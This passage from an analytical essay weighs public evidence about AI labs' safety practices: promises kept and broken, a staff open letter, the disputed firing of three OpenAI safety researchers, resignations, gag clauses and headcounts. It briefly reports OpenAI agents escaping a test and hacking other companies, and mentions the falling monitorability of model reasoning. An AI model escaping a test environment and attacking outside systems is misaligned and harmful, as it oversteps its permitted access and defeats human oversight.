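The failures were at least as large. Khrushchev's removal by his colleagues in October 1964 surprised most Western observers. In *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, Seymour Martin Lipset and Gyorgy Bence (1994) asked why so few academic specialists had expected the Soviet system to collapse. They concluded that some politicians, journalists and dissidents had done better, partly because the specialists had concentrated on how the system kept going.

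Historians could rarely check the analysts' readings against secret records, but Alexander George did something similar for an earlier war. In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), he compared American analysts' inferences from Nazi broadcasts with captured German documents, and most of the inferences he could check were correct. These analysts did well partly because they knew how the propaganda ministry worked and asked what purpose a change in its message would serve.

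Kremlinologists could learn from a change in capitalization because Soviet editors controlled wording so tightly that they rarely changed it by accident. Labs are much looser, so if a phrase disappears from a blog post, it is most likely because somebody rewrote the paragraph. Tracking small changes in wording suits documents that lawyers and executives approve line by line, especially successive versions of a safety framework. It is a poor way to predict a sudden dismissal or a cancelled launch, because the people involved may be hiding it or may not expect it themselves.

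### How to use statements systematically

Listeners tend to remember the remarks that fit what they already believed. A careful researcher would first list every interview that current or former safety staff at the labs gave over a fixed period, such as a year. She would then group the interviews by lab, seniority and whether the speaker still worked there, and choose at random within each group. Otherwise, a few talkative people and one friendly programme would dominate the sample. She would also note which teams never appear, although she could only guess why.

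She would then divide the transcripts into separate claims. For each claim, a coder would record whether it concerns an event, a working practice, an opinion, a forecast or a promise, and whether the speaker saw it firsthand or heard about it. The coder would also note whether the claim makes the employer look good, whether the speaker volunteered it or made it only when questioned, and what evidence could confirm or refute it. The definitions of these categories need examples, and the researcher should test them on transcripts outside the sample.

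Two people should code every claim without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they sort 200 claims by whether outsiders could check them. Both coders call 40 claims checkable and 130 uncheckable, and they disagree about the other 30, so they agree on 85 per cent. Much of that agreement could be luck, because both coders answered "uncheckable" for most of the claims.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). Suppose two coders agree on 85 per cent of the claims, and one calls 30 per cent of them checkable while the other calls 25 per cent checkable. By chance they would agree on 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. For a closely related measure, the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff recommends at least 0.8, or 0.667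 for tentative conclusions, so these coders should tighten their definitions and try again. Field and colleagues' study had no second coder, so it has no kappa. Even a high kappa shows only that two people read the claims in the same way, not that the claims are true.

The last step is to record claims and their outcomes. The researcher would enter each promise or forecast in the speaker's exact words, with its date, and write down the criteria for success or failure before she knew the result. She should include every promise in the sample, because reporters write about broken promises far more often than kept ones.

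### Some promises and what became of them

When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Less than a year later it dissolved the team. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The report fits Jan Leike's complaint about computing power. Kahn's sources said that nobody had made clear how to count the 20 per cent, which could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

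Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* suggests, sympathetically, that OpenAI could no longer keep the promise as competition and the need for capital grew. This doesn't quite fit the promise's wording. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had already secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that should have become easier to provide as the company acquired more chips. The evidence that OpenAI fell short is fairly strong, but it comes from unnamed people, and only internal records of computing use could settle whether it did.

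Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training or delay release if its models outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

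The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. It may have hoped in 2023 that rivals or governments would adopt similar rules, and it may have found the promise easier to make when a pause seemed remote. Shah gave Wiblin a more general reason to distrust firm commitments, which is that researchers change their minds about what works. A few years ago, some wanted to add more writing about AI alignment to models' training data, and now many would rather remove it. That is a good reason not to promise a particular technique, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate, because such a promise leaves the choice of safeguards open.

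Labs have also kept promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger protections for models that might substantially help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 the company introduced those protections with Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. Shortly before that, however, it had narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against some insiders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit.

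| Claim | What happened | Entry in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% of computing power secured to date for superalignment, over four years | Team dissolved in May 2024; unnamed sources said it never got the share | Probably broken |
| Anthropic, September 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Condition weakened in February 2026 | Withdrawn; no public evidence that a pause ever fell due |
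| Anthropic, September 2023: stronger protections for models that could help with biological weapons | Introduced in May 2025 | Kept, after a change to the standard |
| Meta, May 2024: publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Published in February 2025 | Kept |
| Nanda, July 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro set off a cyber early warning | Google's model documentation reports the same | Accurate, on Google's own evidence |

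Five hand-picked cases cannot show how often labs keep their word. They suggest that labs may be less likely to keep promises that require them to give up more, which a larger study could test. The promises that failed would have required a lab to give up scarce chips or its place in the race, while Meta only had to publish a document. Altman's September 2026 pledge to admit embedded evaluators should be recorded now for that study, with a definition of what would count as keeping it.

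### What 1,200 signatures show

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies, staff at several labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signers.

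akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made that day, counted 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but also recruiters, salespeople and a content producer. The list is not a poll of safety teams.

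thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes rough percentages that Andrew Trask calculated from slightly later counts and staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is shaky, because the signers include people from other parts of Google. Across the three companies the share was about 4 per cent. Nobody knows what the other 96 per cent think, and some of them may have found the letter too weak.

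The signers agreed on little beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could refer to today's security problems or to the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but thought this was the right way to get so many people to sign. The ambiguity also means that a signature reveals little about how worried the signer is.

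The signatures are even harder to interpret because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google gave a general statement about developing AI safely. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

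If an employer disapproves of a letter, signing it is risky, and most staff who don't believe in it won't sign. Suppose that 10 per cent of staff who want the option of a slowdown would sign, against 0.5 per cent of those who don't, which gives a signature a likelihood ratio of 20. If the chief executive has signed, the figures might be 15 and 5 per cent, a ratio of 3. These numbers are invented, but approval from above almost certainly lowers the ratio, making a signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes. Anthropic's high share could therefore mean that its staff are more worried than OpenAI's, that they felt freer to sign, or both.

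The timing helps a little. The letter had more than a thousand names on the day it appeared, so most signers had probably signed before their employers publicly endorsed it, though they may have known that their managers approved. The list also gives anonymous signers' employers, so a researcher could test whether people at Meta and Google hid their names more often than people at Anthropic. If they did, that would suggest their companies' silence mattered, although some people may have just wanted to avoid online abuse.

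Employer approval also can't be the only reason lab staff sign open letters. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Signing that letter was riskier than signing the July one, so it is stronger evidence of what staff believed. The July letter asked for government action that would also bind rivals, which suited companies that had already said they could not slow down alone.

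Far fewer people signed a June 2024 letter that criticised the labs' confidentiality agreements and asked them to let staff speak openly about risks. The Hill counted 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nearly half of them, six, were anonymous, compared with fewer than a quarter of the signers in July 2026. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but the difference is what one would expect if staff found it riskier to criticise their employers than to agree with them.

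## What do resignations, firings and whistleblowers show?

People who leave a lab are often freer to criticise it than current staff, but they have usually lost access to the documents that would support their story. This lack of access is a problem in the dispute over three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed at the start of October 2026.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI allowed METR to investigate. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

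*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and METR had contracted him to help analyse records of the Hugging Face attack. About a week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

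Neither side seems to dispute this sequence. They disagree about whether the three broke any rules, and about why OpenAI dismissed them.

### The researchers' account

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In it, they deny leaking anything to The Information. They say they had no reason to, because its article damaged their own attempt to get labs to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor.

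Korbak says that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni had written a proposal for labs to keep their models' reasoning readable. He told the Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had authorised him to speak to.

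Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before her dismissal. In September she opened a sensitive email by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

These are first-hand claims, and OpenAI could disprove several of them if they were false. The researchers' explanation of the company's motive is much weaker evidence. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. But he probably wasn't present when managers decided, so he is inferring this from the timing and the thin reasons they gave him. Balesni has made a similar accusation. He later wrote, in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, that part of him wished the cause had been a badly run investigation, paranoia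 and lack of sleep. That is a real possibility, so OpenAI could have treated all three unfairly without intending to silence anyone.

### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, which appears in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders claimed in a note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that they had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said that a public argument about individual cases would not be productive.

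OpenAI told NPR that the three fired employees had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI objected to what she opened or what she did with it, but the company has not said which.

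This vagueness is hardly any evidence for or against guilt. A company that had invented a pretext would be vague, but one that had found a serious leak would also have good reason to be, because describing the leaked information would reveal it to more people. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing, which is slightly better evidence in his favor, since someone who knew of a damaging message would be less likely to ask for this. However, he predicted in the same post that OpenAI would not do so.

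### What would settle it

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three researchers mishandled, which rule they broke or when. The three have not published the version of the proposal that Balesni sent to Greenblatt, or the permission he says he had. Confidentiality agreements probably still bind them, and some of the Signal messages may no longer exist on anyone's phone. But most of the other evidence should still be in OpenAI's files.

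| Question | Record that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Was there a clear rule at the time? | The policy on outside contacts, with every revision from July to September |
| Did Balesni have permission? | The authorisation, and the text that he sent |
| Did Wang open the email by accident? | Her requests to the IT department, the mailbox log and her message to the executive |
| Did any of the three leak secrets? | The findings of the leak inquiry |
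| Would OpenAI have dismissed a less outspoken employee? | Its treatment of other staff who did the same things |

The comparison with other staff matters most, because the dismissals could still be retaliation even if the first four answers all favoured OpenAI. Companies often tolerate minor breaches until they want to get rid of someone. Korbak told the Journal that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If dozens of OpenAI staff used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, the company would need another explanation for dismissing these three. If it also dismissed people who had never criticised its safety work, retaliation would look less likely. OpenAI already has part of this comparison, because its leak inquiry questioned other employees besides the three.

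Wang has said that the three were not the first people OpenAI pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In at least one similar case, the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The resemblance is suggestive, but a lab that was strict about leaks and indifferent to people's opinions would also sometimes fire safety researchers, because their work involves talking to outsiders.

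### Developments since the dismissals

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and gave the company until 13 November to reply. These are the right questions, but the letter was a request, and OpenAI could legally refuse to answer.

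The lawmakers also repeated a New York Times report that may reveal more than the dispute over the firings. According to the report, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is right, safety advice reached people who could act on it, and they put the schedule first. The story passed from the employees to the newspaper to the lawmakers, so it needs confirmation from the original messages. People are also more likely to notice warnings that came true, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar warnings executives dismissed without any bad result.

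California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Although the case is about the attack rather than the dismissals, it could reveal what safety staff had told their managers.

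The three researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the company signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Staff may find it hard to speak to these evaluators in confidence. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), evaluators from Apollo Research who are approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, but this doesn't help an employee who doesn't want her managers to know.

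### What people who resigned had seen

People who resign publicly usually mix what they saw with what they concluded from it. Outsiders should separate the two. A researcher's job may put her in a good position to report that a request for computing power was refused, but it may not make her any better than other well-informed people at predicting the future of AI.

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his statement that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. He had witnessed both himself, and Kahn's later reporting in *Fortune* supported the complaint about computing power. His best-known line, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", was a judgement about the whole company. Altman conceded in reply that OpenAI had a lot more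 to do and promised to do it.

Two researchers resigned in February 2026, and neither described a manager who overruled a specific safety warning. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his public farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. This observation is too general for anyone to check. He concluded that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only from AI. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

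Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI as it began to test advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the *New York Times*. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these principles, but she feared that advertising revenue would later tempt the company to break them, as she thought had happened at Facebook. This is a forecast, though an informed one, because she had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models and so knew something about its commercial incentives.

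Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a widely shared warning, he said that some of the people who build AI see a real possibility that it will kill everyone. His account is evidence of what his colleagues believed, but it doesn't establish that they were right. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been a shock. That report was public and concerned a rival company, so his resignation reveals little about how Anthropic treated its safety team. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which does show that he meant what he said. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its most advanced research.

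David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI the week news of the three dismissals broke, was better placed to see how the company made decisions. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches and helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted at length in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he described a company that sprints from one launch to the next without taking enough care. He mainly argues that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then finding and fixing their problems guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures will grow as the systems become more capable.

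Robinson's argument is strong, but it doesn't depend on what he saw inside OpenAI. The company itself describes its approach as "iterative deployment", and he cited the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that it had already disclosed. Outsiders would have learned more from an account of one launch that included the warning, the date and the response, although confidentiality may have prevented him from giving it. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* notes that the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which gives the reply some support. Robinson also disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm. This is a reason to be more careful about what he chose to emphasise, but it has no bearing on whether the launches were rushed.

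### Gag clauses and the meaning of silence

Most people who leave a lab say nothing in public. How much outsiders can learn from their silence depends on whether they were free to speak.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause and to keep the clause secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, which for many was worth far more than their salary. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. The exceptions were people whose agreements also forbade OpenAI to criticise them.

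A simple calculation shows how such a clause affects the evidence. Suppose that someone who leaves a safety team criticises the lab in public with probability 0.3 if managers overruled safety advice and 0.1 if they did not, and that an outsider initially considers the two cases equally likely. Criticism raises the outsider's probability that managers overruled the advice from 0.5 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. Silence has a probability of 0.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so it lowers the outsider's probability to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.44.

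Now suppose that a gag clause makes criticism ten times rarer in both cases, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. The ratio is still 3, so criticism again raises the outsider's probability to 0.75. But silence now has probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, so it lowers her probability only from 0.5 to about 0.49.

The difference grows with the number of people who leave. If ten people leave, each decides independently whether to speak out, and all stay silent, the probability that managers overruled safety advice falls to about 0.07 without the clause, but only to 0.45 with it. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about the clause before May 2024, and an outsider who didn't know about it would be far too reassured by the silence.

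A real clause might not reduce both probabilities equally, because people with a serious complaint may be more willing to accept the consequences of speaking than people with a mild one.

| Chance of criticism if managers overruled advice / if they did not | Probability after criticism | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.1 (no clause) | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.03 / 0.01 (clause deters everyone equally) | 0.75 | 0.49 |
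| 0.1 / 0.01 (clause mostly deters mild complaints) | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, fits the description in the bottom row. Transformer reports that he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later. Giving up the equity is evidence that he believed what he said, though he could still have been wrong.

Fear of dismissal could keep staff quiet, as a gag clause does. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. If he is right, silence from OpenAI's safety staff since October is weaker evidence that all is well than their silence in September was, whatever the company intended. His claim is second-hand, and he has an interest in making it. Confidential interviews with current staff could test it, especially if the interviewers had spoken to the same people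 before the dismissals.

### Why a cluster of exits needs a base rate

In 2024 Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, mostly between February and May. It saw signs of a "hollowing out" of the company's safety culture. Whether eight is a lot depends on how many such people OpenAI employed and how many would have left anyway.

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that OpenAI kept 67 per cent of its hires for two years, compared with 80 per cent at Anthropic. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI loses about 18 per cent a year and Anthropic about 11 per cent. At OpenAI's rate, roughly 6 per cent of any group would leave in four months.

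Suppose OpenAI had 50 people "known for their concerns about AI safety". Three of them would normally leave in four months, and the chance of eight or more leaving would be about 1 per cent. If it had 100 such people, six would normally leave, and the chance of eight or more leaving would be about 25 per cent. Whether the eight exits were unusual therefore depends on the size of the group, and nobody can say which figure is closer because there is no list of its members.

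This calculation assumes that people leave independently, which they often don't. Friends follow one another, and colleagues who joined at the same time may reach the same vesting date. One event can also drive out several people. Transformer points out that Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and another of the eight had apparently not signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return after the board dismissed him in November 2023. Their exits may therefore have had a common cause, but it could have been a loss of trust in Altman rather than a series of decisions to overrule safety advice.

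Growth makes it misleading to compare the number of departures over time. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and roughly 10,000 by summer 2026, judging by the percentages Andrew Trask calculated for the July 2026 open letter. At an attrition rate of 18 per cent a year, annual exits would have risen from about 140 to 1,800 even if nobody's opinion of the company had changed. A journalist counting critical farewell posts should therefore expect to find more each year. Dividing the count by the number of people who could have written one would correct for growth.

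Moves to rival labs are ambiguous as well. SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. That might reflect Anthropic's reputation for safety, but better pay, faster growth or a friend on the team could also explain it. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, to do similar work. His move suggests he expected more support there, but it also gave him a commercial interest in OpenAI's reputation. People who leave the industry have no new lab to please, but they may have a book or a campaign to promote.

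The same caution applies to October 2026. Robinson's resignation and the three dismissals became public within days of each other, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch, which covered his exit, did not report any connection. A useful study would compare the exit rate of safety staff with that of other researchers at the same lab with similar seniority and length of service. It would count dismissals and resignations separately, since only a resignation is the employee's choice. If safety staff left at twice the rate of comparable colleagues for a year or more, that would be hard to explain as ordinary turnover.

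### What whistleblower law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected lab employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most of a safety team. A lab may not punish them for reporting a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The law also protects reports that the lab has broken SB 53. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

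SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The protections don't cover contractors or most engineers outside safety work. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a manager, but a lab can take serious risks with AI without breaking any law. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who talk to journalists or independent safety groups.

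The dismissed researchers might therefore have only partial protection. SB 53 would not cover messages to Greenblatt or METR. Korbak's warnings inside OpenAI about monitorability might qualify if he reasonably believed that the danger was specific and substantial, not just a worry about future designs. In a lawsuit, he would have to show that those warnings probably contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. To meet that demanding standard, the company would probably have to produce the records it has so far kept private.

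A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it has not become law. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports about security weaknesses and dangers to public safety even if no law had been broken. Workers could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make them sign these rights away. But it too focuses on reports to the government or within the company, so it would not clearly protect an employee who took her concerns to an outside evaluator.

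The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches from retaliation. It can cover disclosures to the press, for example when an official report has produced no action or the public faces imminent danger. But the AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a lab uses only internally. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but if she were fired for it, she probably could not rely on European law to get her job back.

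## Can safety teams be measured by counting staff, papers and scores?

Unlike interviews, podcasts and whistleblowing, counting a lab's safety staff, papers or policy clauses doesn't depend on someone deciding to talk, and outsiders can repeat the count every year. But they have to decide what to include, and the lab controls much of what they can see.

### Staff counts

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent. Olson called her figures a rough estimate. Mentat adds that she did not disclose her method or define "safety"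 roles, so nobody else can repeat the count.

Mentat also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. An average across four labs this different is not much use for understanding any of them.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives OpenAI only 15 technical safety staff and Google DeepMind 30. Its author looked at each organisation's team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an intuitive guess. The count covered only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. When a reader asked why the figures for some frontier labs were so small, the author conceded that they might be too low. OpenAI was growing quickly, but growth alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between 15 and 200, so the two counts almost certainly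 used different definitions.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees. Fifty of them do alignment research, study how models work internally or test for dangerous capabilities. If only they count as safety staff, the share is 5 per cent. Another 150 build filters against misuse, investigate abuse or write safety policy, and including them raises the share to 20 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the lab's press office will probably cite the higher one and its critics the lower.

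A team can also grow while its share of the lab's staff falls. If the lab doubles to 2,000 people and the narrow team grows from 50 to 80, the team is 60 per cent larger but its share drops from 5 to 4 per cent. The absolute number affects how much work gets done, since 80 people can run more tests than 50. The share may matter more for influence, because the team now has about twice as many colleagues to persuade.

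Even a company's total headcount can be uncertain. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, but the LinkedIn-based percentages for the July open letter imply that it had about 10,000 by summer. OpenAI may have hired faster than it planned, or the LinkedIn figure may include contractors and former employees who never updated their profiles.

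Professional profiles are even less reliable for identifying safety staff. A researcher could search for job titles that contain "safety" or "alignment", but OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers "member of technical staff" whatever they work on. One remedy is to compare two incomplete samples, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations. Suppose that profiles identify 60 safety staff at a lab, the author lists of its safety papers identify 50, and 30 people are in both groups. The author lists include half of the 60 people identified from profiles. If they also include half of the remaining safety staff, the team has about 100 members. The true number is probably higher, because people who publish are also more likely to describe their work online, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

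Another way to count safety staff is to ask the labs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, asked each company how many technical staff its safety teams had. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers.

Former employees sometimes supply information that outsiders lack. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. A former colleague knows more about who did what than LinkedIn profiles show, but outsiders can't check who was counted.

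Even a perfect headcount would not measure a team's resources or authority. A team of 50 with enough computing power and a say in launches could achieve more than a team of 200 with neither. OpenAI's superalignment team, for example, was short of computing power, which a headcount would not have shown.

### Paper counts

Papers are easier to count than people because they have dates, authors and abstracts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

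They then used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help decide which papers were about safety and reliability, and to sort those into eight categories. They identified 1,178 such papers, about one in eight. Companies produced 383 of these and universities 795. The study's table also lists 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers as "All Generative AI". These two figures seem to exclude the safety papers, because they add up to exactly 1,178 less than the full total. If so, safety made up about 15 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'.

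Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper and half the citations. Counted this way, OpenAI had 64 papers on generative AI of any kind in just over five years, and Anthropic had 62.

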